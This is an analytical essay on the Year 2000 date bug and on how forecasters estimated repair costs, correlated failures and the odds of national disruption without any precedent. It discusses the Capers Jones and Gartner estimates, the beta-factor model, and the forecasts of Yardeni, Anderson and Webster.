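# The Year 2000 Bug as a Test of Forecasting Technology Failures Without Precedent

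## What the date bug was and why many systems could fail at once

The Year 2000 problem, also known as Y2K or the millennium bug, was a fault in how computers stored dates. Many programs kept only the last two digits of a year and assumed the century was the twentieth, so on 1 January 2000 they would act as if the year were 1900. The fault turned up in banking and payroll software, personal computers and some embedded systems, which are computers built into other devices such as pump controllers. Governments and companies spent much of the late 1990s finding and repairing it. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for this figure is poor. Martyn Thomas ran Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K services, so he knows the work from inside but also has a stake in how people remember it.

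Forecasters knew the date of the failure, and any programmer could easily explain its cause. But forecasters had no earlier case to study, because no computer had ever run through the turn of a century. People who now try to forecast whether widely used AI systems might fail together also lack a comparable precedent.

### How two digits produce an error

Storing years as two digits was at first a sensible way to save space. Businesses fed data into early computers on punched cards with eighty columns, and each digit took up a column. Memory was also expensive. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives a cost of about $1 per byte for an IBM machine of the early 1960s. Few programmers expected their code to last until 2000. They kept using two-digit years after memory became cheap because new programs had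 to exchange data with old ones.

A program that calculates age by subtracting two-digit years gets the right answer in 1999 for someone born in 1965: 99 − 65 = 34. A year later it gets 00 − 65 = −65. Depending on how the rest of the program was written, it may stop because an age can't be negative, or it may drop the minus sign and treat the customer as 65, who might then qualify for a pension thirty years early. The Senate committee gave the example of the seven years from July 1998 to July 2005, which a faulty program could return as 93 years or as −7. The committee also warned that a program might produce wrong data that nobody noticed until much later. This is a problem for forecasters because a quiet New Year's Day would not rule out such errors.

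Two-digit years were already ambiguous before 2000 for people over 100. In 1992, Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, received an invitation to join an infant class because her birth year was recorded as "88", and subtracting 88 from 92 gave an age of 4.

Two-digit years also cause sorting errors. Many files held dates as year, month, day, so 31 December 1999 was 991231 and 1 January 2000 was 000101. In ascending order, the newer record comes first. Neumann, a computer scientist who collects reports of computer failures, lists many date faults in *Y2K Redux* (2020). One involved an emergency-call system in Oakland, California, that gave priority to the earliest calls. Calls from 2000 would have seemed to date from 1900.

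Expiry dates caused some failures before 2000. A program that assumes every year begins with 19 treats a payment card expiring in 00 as if it had expired in 1900. The card therefore fails on the day the bank issues it, which may be years before 2000. Thomas repeats, as hearsay, a story that the British retailer Marks and Spencer turned away a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system calculated that the meat was nearly 90 years old.

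The leap day could cause a slightly different fault. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 1900 had 365 days and 2000 had 366. A program that takes 00 to be 1900 will reject 29 February 2000, and may also reject 31 December, because that is day 366 of a year in which it expects 365. Even a program with four-digit years could fail if its author knew the rule about 100 but forgot the one about 400. Authors who knew only that leap years come every four years got 2000 right by luck. The leap day was probably a small part of the problem, at least on personal computers. Thomas says his teams never found a personal computer that got the leap year wrong.

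Some programmers had also used certain years as codes, such as 99 for "last record in the file" or 00 for "ignore this record". A repair team could not find these codes by looking only for places where a program subtracted or sorted dates.

### Three repairs and what each left unsolved

People in the industry used "remediation" to mean finding the systems that mishandled dates and repairing or replacing them before they failed. In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published four rules a system had to meet to count as ready. No value of the current date should interrupt its operation, and date functions should behave the same before, during and after 2000. It should recognise 2000 as a leap year. The century should be either explicit in the data or recoverable by an unambiguous rule, which allowed more than one kind of repair. NIST, the US standards agency, counted three basic repair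 techniques, apart from replacing or retiring the system.

**Expansion** means widening the year field from two digits to four, so that 65 becomes 1965. Thomas thinks this was the best repair because it leaves no ambiguity. But it was slow, because the width of a field is part of a database's structure. James Fallows, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1999, described how changing it affected every other program that reads the same data. A company's suppliers and customers might also convert in a different month, or never, so GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies from the auditors of the US Congress, told them to build "bridges", small programs that translate dates between converted and unconverted systems. The extra digits could also cause failures. Neumann lists a bank that switched to four-digit years and broke down on 1 October 1999, when something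 in the system cut 10/01/1999 to 0/01/1999.

**Windowing** keeps two-digit years in the data and adds a rule for guessing the century, based on a pivot year the programmer picks. In an example from *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, a program with a pivot of 30 reads 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999 and 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. Windowing was cheaper and quicker than expansion because it needed only small local changes to programs and none to the files. But the same program would read the start date of an insurance policy that began on 1 January 1929 as 2029. Connected systems must also use the same pivot. If one firm uses 20 and its supplier uses 30, the firm reads the year 25 as 1925 and the supplier reads it as 2025. Every window also runs out eventually, and with a pivot of 30, the program reads 2030 as 1930.

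People argued about that last weakness at the time. In Route Fifty's *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (1999), defenders of the method expected it to work for several years and expected agencies to replace the systems before the windows closed. Arnold, a critic from the computer company Wang, replied that people had said the same thing when they first dismissed the year 2000 problem. Shirley Malia, who chaired the federal chief information officers' Y2K committee, answered that agencies now had an inventory of their systems, which they had lacked before, and far fewer places to check. She had a point, but an inventory only helps if someone keeps it up to date. A short-sighted temporary fix to Neumann's mail system failed on 1 January 2001, and in January 2020 he and Thomas asked whether new date faults came from windows that closed that year.

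**Setting the clock back**, usually by 28 years, changes the date a program receives and leaves the program itself alone. *Date Compression and Year 2000 Challenges* explains that weekdays and dates line up again every 28 years between 1901 and 2099, so 4 July falls on a Saturday in both 1998 and 2026. A machine set to 1972 on 1 January 2000 would therefore have the right weekday and the right leap year. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) says the advantage is that nobody has to touch the program's logic, and only the dates on screens and reports change. However, every date entering or leaving the system needs translation, and any route the team forgets will carry dates that are 28 years out. Old records must be shifted too, which can bring back the century error. A customer born in 1925 shifts to 1897, which the machine stores as 97. The method also stops working after 2027, when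 the slow clock reaches the end of 99.

Each of these repairs meant changing old code that few people understood, or adding code around it. Thomas once asked 60 departmental IT directors from one of Britain's largest listed groups whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident they could. Neumann's list includes a Y2K upgrade at London Electricity that left 2,000 customers without power for days. Forecasts therefore had to account for errors introduced by repairs as well as for systems left unrepaired.

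### Independent failures, shared failures and cascades

Computers often failed in the 1990s, and the economy coped. Thomas writes that the date bug was different because it could make very many systems fail at once.

Two failures, A and B, are independent if one happening does not change the probability of the other, so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). A disk crash at a bank in Leeds and a software error at a bakery in Ohio are independent for most purposes.

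A common-mode failure is the failure of many systems at about the same time because they share a defect, component or trigger. Reliability engineers usually say "common cause failure" and keep "common mode" for a narrower class of it, though Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the field still has no generally accepted definition after nearly fifty years. They split the shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is whatever makes several items vulnerable to it, such as the same software or procedures. In the date bug, the root cause was the missing century. The coupling was unusually wide because systems from different makers, even those that had never exchanged data, followed the same convention for years and the same calendar. Using two different suppliers is a standard defence against shared faults, but it would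 have been little help if both stored years as two digits.

A case from 1996 shows how one date error could threaten several sites at once. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body created under the United Nations, described an aluminium plant whose control system subtracted the number of the day from 366. On 31 December 1996, day 366 of a leap year, the answer was 0, and the program accepted only positive numbers. The plant shut down and its equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software and avoided a shutdown only because its staff heard the news in time to override the system by hand.

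In a cascade, by contrast, failure spreads because one system depends on another that has failed, and the two need not share a defect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) makes the same distinction, requiring that the shared cause of a common cause failure not be the failure of another component. Fallows reports that a CIA officer, Lawrence Gershwin, described a feared cascade to the Senate. Date faults would cut off the power grid in the former Soviet Union, and a Chernobyl-type reactor would begin to shut down. Its cooling pumps would need electricity for several days, but the diesel generators would run out of fuel and the core would melt. Only the grid needs to contain the date fault in this scenario, because generators in perfect order could still run out of diesel.

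Forecasters look for common-mode failures by searching for the same fault in unconnected places, and for cascades by tracing who depends on whom. The two can combine. A utility that loses one plant can normally borrow power from a neighbour, but a shared fault might disable the neighbour's plants on the same night.

### The same average, a different worst case

If 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of failing on 1 January and the failures are independent, the expected number of failures is 10, and the actual number will nearly always be close to that. The chance of more than 20 failures is under two in a thousand, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

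Now suppose that all 1,000 run the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a fatal date fault. Each organisation still has a 1% chance of failing, and the expected number of failures is still 10, but now either none fail, with probability 99%, or all of them do.

If n organisations each fail with probability p, and any two failures have correlation ρ, the variance of the number that fail is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3 when ρ is 0, about 32 when ρ is only 0.1, and about 100 when ρ is 1. So a forecaster who gets p exactly right but leaves out ρ can still be badly wrong about the size of the worst case.

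In the shared case, the most likely outcome by far is that nothing happens. Because 1 January 2000 would come only once, an uneventful morning would barely help distinguish an imaginary danger from a real 1% chance of total failure.

The date bug fell somewhere between the extremes. All the systems shared the trigger, but thousands of different programmers had written the code, and the same two digits might corrupt a heading in one program and stop another from running. Nobody could therefore determine the right value of ρ from the shared date alone.

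### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers had met a version of this problem in nuclear plants, where safety depends on backup equipment and a shared fault can disable the backup together with the original. Their most common tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a unit's failures into those that happen to it alone and those that strike all the units together, and β is the shared fraction. For two identical units that each fail with probability p,

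P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)p]² + βp.

The first term is the chance that both units fail separately, and the second is the chance of one shared failure. If p = 0.01 and a tenth of failures are shared (β = 0.1), the first term is 0.009², or 0.000081, and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, which is about eleven times the 0.0001 chance that both would fail if they were independent.

Nearly all of that comes from the second term, which adding more backups does not reduce. A third identical unit would bring the joint probability down to about 0.0010, compared with 0.000001 if the failures were independent. For the date bug, β could be far higher than 0.1. The International Y2K Cooperation Center wrote that redundancy was "no help" for industrial controllers, because the spare had a similar design and would fail just like the primary.

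The choice of β is the model's weak point. Rausand and Lundteigen describe estimating it from expert judgement, checklists, or operating data. One widely used checklist, in the safety standard IEC 61508, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of safety systems and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its scores look rather arbitrary. The model also assumes that a shared cause always makes every unit fail, which is a reasonable simplification for two pumps in one building but a poor one for a thousand companies with different software.

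### From the first warnings to 2000

The warnings came decades early, and organised effort began only about five years before the deadline.

- **1965.** Developers of Multics, an early operating system, saw that the programming language COBOL would have trouble in 2000 and gave their own system a clock that avoided it, as Neumann recalls.
- **1995.** The problem became prominent in the United States. A British survey of 535 organisations in May found that 70% of IT managers were fully aware of it, against 15% of senior managers, and that 8% of organisations had carried out a full audit.
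- **1996.** The British government and industry bodies launched Taskforce 2000 to raise awareness among companies.
- **1997.** GAO put the problem on its list of high-risk government areas in February, a step that GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) later recalled. By the end of August only half of the 24 main federal departments and agencies reported that they had finished assessing their systems.
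- **1998.** The US Senate's special committee began work in April, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath*, and the G8 governments took up the subject at their Birmingham summit in May.
- **1999.** The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February, with World Bank money and less than eleven months to go.

Companies kept logs of ordinary computer failures throughout this period. Such logs can give a decent estimate of p for causes that have already been at work, but not for a trigger that has never occurred. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide had made the general point in 1989 that operating data may miss rare events with high consequences. The date bug was a harder case because outage logs could not show what share of systems had the fault or how correlated their failures would be. Repairs were also changing the systems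 month by month, so even a perfect record from 1997 would have been out of date.

The early date failures of the 1990s, such as rejected cards and misdated insurance renewals, were the closest thing to evidence. But they happened one at a time, during the working week, when the supplier's engineers were available to help by phone.

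## Counting the systems at risk and the share expected to fail

Analysts had no record of similar failures to work from, so they built their forecasts from counts. They estimated how much software existed and how much of it handled dates, put a price on repairing each unit, guessed how much the repair teams would miss, and multiplied. In a post to a Y2K mailing list, Rob Jones (1997) described this sequence as a chain running from the amount of code to be repaired to the financial impact. He worried that analysts assumed at each step that the previous estimate was good.

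In 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found no agreed estimate of the worldwide cost and quoted two figures. One came from Capers Jones, chairman of the consultancy Software Productivity Research, and the other from the Gartner Group, a firm of technology analysts.

### Capers Jones's model

In version 5.2 of *The Global Economic Impact of the Year 2000 Software Problem*, dated January 1997, Jones put the worldwide cost at more than $1.6 trillion, including over $300 billion for litigation and damages. The committee also took from this paper the estimate that 36 million programs would have to be searched for dates.

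Jones measured software in function points, which count what a program does for its users (the inputs it accepts, the files it keeps, the reports it prints) regardless of its length. The economist Strassmann (1997) explained in *Numbers Add Up to a Bigger Year 2000 Disaster* that a single function point may take 200 to 450 lines in assembly language but only 15 to 40 in Smalltalk. Counting lines can therefore make the same payroll program look ten times bigger in one language than in another.

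The repair estimate for the United States can be reproduced from three figures. Jones put the country's stock of software at 1.7 billion function points. According to Tech Monitor's summary of his book, he thought about 8% of these were sensitive to dates, from about 5% in manufacturing to 11% in wholesale and retail, and that each date-sensitive point would cost $534 on average to repair. Multiplying the three gives about $73 billion, and his published figure was "over $70bn". Strassmann puts the effort behind the estimate at 6 million person-months for about 100 million function points, or roughly 17 per person per month.

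Jones then added $60 billion for databases, $47 billion for test libraries, hardware and repairs that introduced new errors, and $100 billion for litigation, which brought the American total to $277 billion. His later papers and slides, which survive with his letters to the programmer Bob Bemer in Jones and Bemer (1998), *Hidden, Encoded, and Encrypted Dates*, give a similar breakdown for the world. They list $1.335 trillion before 2000 and $300 billion for litigation, a total of $1.635 trillion, which fits the figure in version 5.2. If the breakdown was the same in 1997, repairs made up about four-fifths of the famous $1.6 trillion. By 1998 Jones was also counting damage and recovery costs from software not repaired in time, and his world total rose to $3.6 trillion.

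The worldwide count is much less solid than the American one. Jones evidently scaled up his American numbers, since his world stock of 10.2 billion function points is exactly six times his American stock, and his worldwide damage and recovery costs are exactly five times the American ones. For the European Union, he seems to have inferred the amount of software from the number of programmers. His table gives Germany 550,000 software staff and 440 million function points, and Britain 390,000 staff and 312 million, which is exactly 800 function points per person in both cases. The ratios for the other countries are round numbers between 700 and 800. He acknowledged some of the uncertainty, calling his estimate of 12 million American applications with date problems "partly speculative", with a large margin of error, though one of his slides gives the total as 12,020,625.

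The next input is the share of applications that would still contain the fault in January 2000. Jones's best cases were 15% for the United States, 25% for the countries adopting the euro and 35% elsewhere, and he used 20% for the world. He noted that software repairs are never 100% efficient, and elsewhere in the same slides he put the industry's average success at removing defects at about 85%. The American 15% therefore looks like the industry's usual failure rate applied to a new kind of fault. He did distinguish between the ways programmers had written dates. He expected repair teams to find 99% of explicit dates, 80% of indirect ones (such as "hire date plus 12 months") and 60% of those hidden inside longer numbers, and he entered a question mark for encrypted dates.

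Fifteen months later, in Enterprise Systems Journal's *Stalking the Y2K Phantom Menace* (1999), Jones still said that at least 15% of applications would not be ready in time. If the 15% had come from measured progress, it should have changed as the work went on.

Jones also expected severe trouble if repair teams missed 10% of the problems. At 20% a recession was possible, at 30% a depression, and at 50% governments would collapse. These thresholds were pure judgement. He did not model how a given number of faulty programs would interrupt trade or tax collection, and no country had ever experienced any of these levels of failure.

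### One estimate worked through

The largest item in Jones's American damage estimate is management information systems, the software that runs payrolls, accounts and orders. He multiplied three numbers:

damage = applications with date problems × share not repaired in time × cost of each unrepaired application

The result is 4,687,500 × 0.18 × $225,000, or about $190 billion, which is nearly half of his $397 billion for all software. The $225,000 is $75,000 in damage plus $150,000 for recovery.

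The cost per application is the least certain of the three. Jones could compare the count with his clients' inventories, and the share with the industry's record of repairs. But very few applications had yet run into the date, so he had almost nothing to compare the $225,000 with. The Senate committee expected recovery from a mission-critical failure to cost from $20,000 to $3.5 million. Jones's figure could be ten times higher or lower and still fall within that range.

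| Change to Jones's inputs | Unrepaired applications | Cost of each | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 843,750 | $225,000 | $190 billion |
| Cost divided by ten | 843,750 | $22,500 | $19 billion |
| Cost multiplied by ten | 843,750 | $2,250,000 | $1.9 trillion |
| Share unrepaired falls to 1.8% | 84,375 | $225,000 | $19 billion |
| Nobody repairs anything | 4,687,500 | $225,000 | $1.05 trillion |

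With the other types of software unchanged, the total for the United States would be about $226 billion at the low cost and $2.1 trillion at the high one. Errors in the inputs also multiply, so if all three numbers are too high by a factor of three, which would not be surprising, the answer is too high by a factor of 27.

Jones's estimate also lacks a fourth factor, the failure rate of unrepaired applications. He assigned a cost of $225,000 to each one, so he either assumed that they would all fail or included the harmless cases in the average cost. He did expect severe faults, estimating that half of all year 2000 defects would stop a system or make it unusable, compared with 5% of defects in ordinary commercial software. But a program that prints "1900" at the top of a report also has an unrepaired fault, which costs its owner almost nothing. If only one unrepaired application in ten caused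 real trouble, the $190 billion would again fall to $19 billion.

### A dollar a line

Gartner's estimate used a simpler rule, under which any company could allow about a dollar for each line of code it owned. According to Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996), Gartner reached its worldwide figure by multiplying 575 billion lines in service by $1.10 per line, assuming that people would check and rewrite all of them. The result was $632 billion, which Gartner rounded to $600 billion.

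Gartner usually estimated the cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $200 billion in the United States. These figures appear in *Estimating Millennium Resources* by QSM, a firm that sells methods for estimating software projects. The low end may reflect a smaller count of lines of code. ITAM's lecture slide *Costs of Y2K* credits Gartner with an estimate of 225 billion lines "to be fixed", which at $1.10 a line comes to about $250 billion. Gartner was still giving the same range in May 1999, according to Computerworld Australia's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999), although companies had learned a great deal about their own code over the previous three years.

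Nobody knew how many lines of code there were. Course notes from the University of Cantabria cite an estimate of about 250 billion lines under maintenance in 2000, whereas Jones's figure for the world was 1,164 billion. At $1.10 a line, these counts imply repair costs of $275 billion and $1.28 trillion, roughly the full range of consultants' estimates, which QSM put at $300 billion to $1.2 trillion. The consultancy Cap Gemini's estimate of nearly $900 billion, which Cabanis reported in *A Status Report on the Century's Largest Project*, falls within that range.

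The price per line was just as uncertain, because it depended on the method of repair. A price list in the Jones and Bemer papers gives 10 cents a line for a fixed window, 18 cents for shifting the dates, 50 cents for expanding the year fields in-house, and $1.25 for paying an outside firm to expand them. These prices leave out some of the testing, but the highest is still more than twelve times the lowest. Gartner's $1.10 is near the top of that range. By April 1998 Jones thought it was too late to rely on expansion alone, and expected windows and bridges to be the main methods.

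Gartner's critics disputed how many date routines needed work. Charles Billingsley of Input, a rival firm of market analysts, said that programs did not use about 80% of their date routines for calculation, so those routines did not need changing. On that view the bill would fall to $120 billion, and Input's own forecast was $56 billion. Bruce Hall of Gartner answered, correctly, that companies would still have to pay people to search the code to find out which routines mattered. He also cited a client that had checked about 55 million lines and found roughly 1 million date routines, of which 75% might need fixing. But one company is weak evidence for a worldwide rate, and routines that "might need fixing" could include some that did not. The 75% also applies to routines, while Gartner priced every line, including the great majority that never touched a date.

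Organisations doing the work expected to spend much less than consultants estimated. QSM contrasted the US federal government's budget of $2.3 billion with consultants' estimates of around $30 billion for the Defense Department alone. These budgets also proved too low. By February 1999 the Senate committee expected federal spending to exceed $7.5 billion, and AT&T had raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million. Thomas's rough estimate of what the world spent falls within Gartner's range.

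People also treated repair estimates as a measure of how bad the disaster would be. Strassmann called the $600 billion far more than the combined cost of the Kobe and Los Angeles earthquakes and Hurricane Andrew. But those disaster figures are for damage already done, while the $600 billion was for work meant to prevent damage. More repair should normally mean less damage. Jones separated repair costs from damage in his American tables, but for the European Union he told readers to expect about $4 of damage for every $1 spent on repairs, because he doubted that much more than 65% of the software would be ready. Applying this ratio to a country that halved its repair budget would halve the forecast damage too.

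### Gartner's country ratings

Gartner also predicted what share of each country's companies would suffer a "mission-critical" failure because of the date bug. Jim Duggan, a research director at the firm, presented the ratings at a conference in Asia, and Computerworld New Zealand printed the list. He expected about 40% of companies worldwide to have such a failure.

| Level | Companies expected to fail | Examples |
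|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia |
| 2 | 33% | France, Italy, Brazil, South Korea |
| 3 | 50% | Germany, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia |
| 4 | 66% | China, Russia, Indonesia, Nigeria |

The Senate committee reported that Gartner collected information every quarter from more than 15,000 companies and government bodies in 87 countries, and used it to predict when problems would occur. Such surveys can measure how far repairs have got, but not what share of companies at a given stage will fail, because no company had yet passed the date. Gartner had to estimate those shares itself, and its figures of about one in seven, a third, a half and two thirds look like judgements.

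The list has other signs of rough sorting. Egypt and Kenya each appear in both level 3 and level 4. Gartner rated industries on the same four levels, with banking at 1 and electric power at 3, but the published list has no rule for combining country and industry ratings. It is therefore unclear whether an American power company belonged with the 15% or the 50%. The worldwide figure of 40% is lower than the simple average of about 48% for the countries listed, so Gartner probably gave more weight to the better-prepared economies, though Duggan did not explain the weighting.

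A larger problem is that the published ratings did not define "mission-critical failure". The phrase could cover both a payroll run that finishes a day late and a factory that closes for two weeks, and companies differ in which systems they call critical. Without a definition, nobody could have checked the 15% figure against events in 2000.

The choice of unit matters just as much. If a company has 20 critical systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Gartner's 15% of American companies is therefore compatible with fewer than one critical system in a hundred failing. Jones's 15% was a share of applications, so it does not agree with Gartner's figure, though a reader who saw both might think it did. A company with 20 applications, each with an independent 15% chance of being unrepaired, would have a 96% chance of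 having at least one unrepaired application.

The ratings also depended on how late each country was. Gartner put Saudi Arabia and Venezuela 12 to 18 months behind the United States and placed both in level 3. A lag leads directly to failures only if late starters need as long as early ones to finish repairs. By Jones's estimate, a large company that expanded all its year fields could need more than 36 months, but windows and bridges often took less than 22. A company that started in January 1998 would miss the deadline by a year if it expanded its year fields, but could meet it with windows and bridges.

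Howard Rubin, a researcher who measured software projects, also inferred outcomes from plans. He surveyed 100 of the Fortune 500 companies for Cap Gemini, which sold year 2000 repairs, and found that two thirds had no detailed plan. From this he extrapolated that up to 45% of American GDP might still be exposed at the turn of the century. However, 87% of the companies expected more than half of their systems to be ready by January 1999. Rubin had reason to doubt them, but the lack of a detailed plan is weak evidence of how ready a company will be two years later.

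Young, in *Reflection on Y2K*, found that even companies that started late usually beat the deadline. He relied on the recollections of people who worked on the projects, who may remember their own work too favourably. Some late starters may also have met the deadline by doing less. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* advised organisations that had fallen behind to cut the amount of work, since the date was fixed. Two companies could therefore both finish on time with very different amounts of old code still untouched.

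## Putting a probability on national disruption without past cases

Counts of programs gave forecasters a rough idea of how many systems might still mishandle dates in January 2000, but not of whether the failures would disrupt a whole country. Jones had used judgement to estimate the national effects, and Gartner's ratings covered only individual companies. National planners wanted to know how likely the power was to fail or the economy to shrink. Some forecasters compared the bug with an earlier shock, some relied on their own experience, and some polled the people doing the repairs. A group at the US Naval War College wrote scenarios and declined to put probabilities on them.

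### Information as a kind of oil

The best-known forecast came from Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell. Yardeni (1998) reasoned in *Year 2000 Recession?* that the world economy needs information much as it needs oil, so an interruption in the supply of information would slow many activities and stop others. He based his forecast on the recession that followed the 1973 oil crisis, when American output fell 3.7% over five quarters.

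He put the probability at 30% in July 1997 and raised it to 40% in November. In January 1998 he announced that he would probably go to 60% if the next quarterly report on the federal government's repairs was as worrying as the last, and in March he decided that it was. By July he was at 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998), and thought American output could fall 5% over 12 to 24 months. Saying in advance what evidence would change his mind was good practice. He also wrote that there was "nothing scientific" about the number and that he had no rigorous economic model behind it. He gave a probability to show how convinced and concerned he was.

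The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Some important systems will not be ready in time.
2. Their failure will interrupt the flow of information well beyond their owners.
3. An economy short of information shrinks as one short of oil does.
4. The fall will be about as deep as in 1973–74.

Hardly anyone disputed that some systems would be late, but Yardeni had little evidence of how many. He had no progress reports from companies, so he assumed that the slow pace of federal agencies was fairly typical. He could read about the agencies because they had to report every quarter, but that doesn't make them a fair sample of banks and factories. By that autumn, as Heaster (1998) reported in *Y2K guru is upbeat on beating the bug*, he was more optimistic about federal progress than he had ever been. Yet *Y2K's Modest Bite* (1998), an article from November, still put his odds of a recession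 at 70%. If bad federal reports raised the odds, good ones should have lowered them, unless there was bad news from somewhere else. There may have been, since he thought most foreign countries were barely aware of the problem.

The economy already coped with everyday computer failures, so Yardeni went too far when he also believed that the date change would be a non-event only if people fixed the whole global network. His better argument for failures spreading was that each organisation chose for itself which systems were critical and which it could leave to fail. A company might therefore abandon a system that its customers could not do without, and the customers might not find out until January.

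The comparison with oil is the weakest part of Yardeni's forecast. One barrel of oil can replace another, so a shortage anywhere raises the price for everyone. But if a bakery in Ohio loses its invoices, invoices don't become scarcer elsewhere. The bakery can't buy replacements, but it can start repairing its program that morning or go back to paper, whereas an oil importer has to wait for the exporters. Yardeni also expected prices to fall in 2000, by 5% at worst, so he was predicting a slump as deep as that of the 1970s without the jump in prices that came with it.

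As for the depth of the recession, he noted that a 3.7% fall in 2000 would return output to its early 1998 level, as if damaged computers could support only the economy of three years earlier. This comparison converts the 3.7% into years and does not estimate computing capacity. He did not start from any share of failed systems, so he could have made the same argument for a milder or deeper recession.

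He also described ways a recession could start without any computer failing. Banks might refuse credit to companies that looked unready, or worried consumers might stop spending. Bruce Webster, a consultant and author, suggested in Utne Reader's *Biggest Y2K Problem Will Be Economic, Says Author* that companies would stockpile materials in 1999 and then cut their orders in early 2000. These routes are plausible, but they mean that a recession in 2000 would not have shown that computers had failed, and that a widely believed forecast could have helped cause one.

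Most economists expected the bug to have very little effect on the economy. The forecasts in *Y2K's Modest Bite* of its effect on growth in 2000 ranged from −1.0 to +0.4 percentage points and averaged −0.3. John Koskinen, who led the White House's year 2000 council, told a conference that economists "saw no risk" of a recession from the bug, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*. If the average of −0.3 came entirely from a small chance of Yardeni's 5% slump, that chance would be 0.3 ÷ 5, or 6%. This is a rough estimate, since the forecasters may have been thinking of many small costs and gains. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary economic models have no term for computers failing together.

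### Two experts and their own probabilities

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, gave his estimates at a seminar for the university's departments in July 1998. He thought they were fairly typical of those made by engineers working on the problem. Anderson (1999) explained in *The Millennium Bug* what he had meant by each estimate.

| Probability | Outcome for Britain | What Anderson had in mind |
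|---|---|---|
| 5% | Serious national disruption | Power cuts of more than 48 hours, a failure of the banking system, or a breakdown in benefit payments leading to unrest |
| 15% | Lesser but significant disruption | Local utilities failing in some parts of the country |
| 60% | Indirect harm from failures abroad | A shortage of memory chips or, most likely, a fall in share prices |
| 20% | No measurable damage to the economy | "Quite possible but don't bet on it" |

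He said the 5% was only an order of magnitude. If that means it could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the range runs from under 2% to 15%. He wanted his audience to conclude that a national breakdown probably wouldn't happen but that a contingency plan was worth making, and both conclusions hold across that range. If there was chaos in January, the university could send its students home and teach the missing lectures later in the year, as it had done during outbreaks of plague.

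He based the 15% on a comparison of spending. The local water company was spending about £30 million on the bug, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1% of that, and he doubted that their systems were different enough to justify the gap. He had noticed a similar gap between countries, with British companies such as BT and Unilever spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. Somebody was making a mistake, but he could not tell from the comparison whether British firms were wasting their money or the others were heading for trouble.

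The 60% has a different weakness. Anderson thought failures abroad would most likely reach Cambridge by ending the boom in share prices, and he cited Yardeni for this. A reader who treated the two men's forecasts as independent would have counted part of Yardeni's opinion twice.

The four probabilities add up to 100%, so Anderson treated the outcomes as alternatives, although a power failure in Britain and a shortage of chips from Asia could easily happen together. He presumably meant each figure as the probability that the outcome would be the worst one to happen. He also left no obvious place for minor trouble at home, such as a week of late payments.

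Two years before the seminar, Anderson had bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly because of the bug. By December 1999, after the university had checked its own systems, he thought the risks to Britain were minor, and he hadn't got round to fixing the well, which had broken.

Webster divided his probabilities more finely, over eleven levels of harm from 0 to 10. In *Darker Than You Think*, Webster (1999) raised his probability of level 5 (a recession like that of 1982) or worse from about 34% to about 70% after reading the Senate committee's report of March 1999. He was struck by how many companies had refused to answer the committee even when it promised confidentiality. This was weaker evidence than he thought, because a cautious lawyer might advise silence whether or not the company was ready.

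His stated predictions were also one level worse than the most likely levels in his table. Before the report, the most likely level was 4 but he said he predicted 5, and afterwards it was 5 but he said 6.

### Asking the people doing the repairs

Webster was also co-chair of the Washington D.C. Year 2000 Group, which had about 2,000 members, including consultants, executives and lawyers. The group ran two simple surveys in 1998 and a fuller one by e-mail in February and March 1999. Atlee, who republished the 1999 results with a commentary, reports 337 usable replies. If the questionnaire went to every member, about one in six answered, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

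Respondents rated the trouble they expected from 0 to 10, with separate ratings for the economy, business, infrastructure, society and government. Optimists mostly chose 1 to 3, pessimists chose 3 to 7, and about 15% of respondents chose 8 to 10, so an overall average would have described few of them. About 65% rated the trouble for infrastructure at 4 or higher, while 65% rated the effect on society at 4 or lower. Forty-five percent expected a mild six-month recession. Long adds in *New survey sees no great healthcare ills* that the 1998 surveys had been more pessimistic.

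The public was calmer. In December 1998 Gallup (1999) found that 29% of Americans expected serious economic problems or worse, and a year later only 9% did. Repairers knew more about the faults than the public did, but each mainly knew the systems they had worked on and could infer little from them about the power grid or the banks.

To get a probability from a survey, the pollster has to ask respondents for one. If 45% of respondents expect a mild recession, that does not mean the chance of one is 45%. Suppose 100 experts all think the chance is 40%. Asked what they expect, none of them will say a recession. If they all raise their estimate to 60%, all of them will. The share who expect a recession then rises from 0 to 100%, although each expert's estimate has risen by only 20 percentage points.

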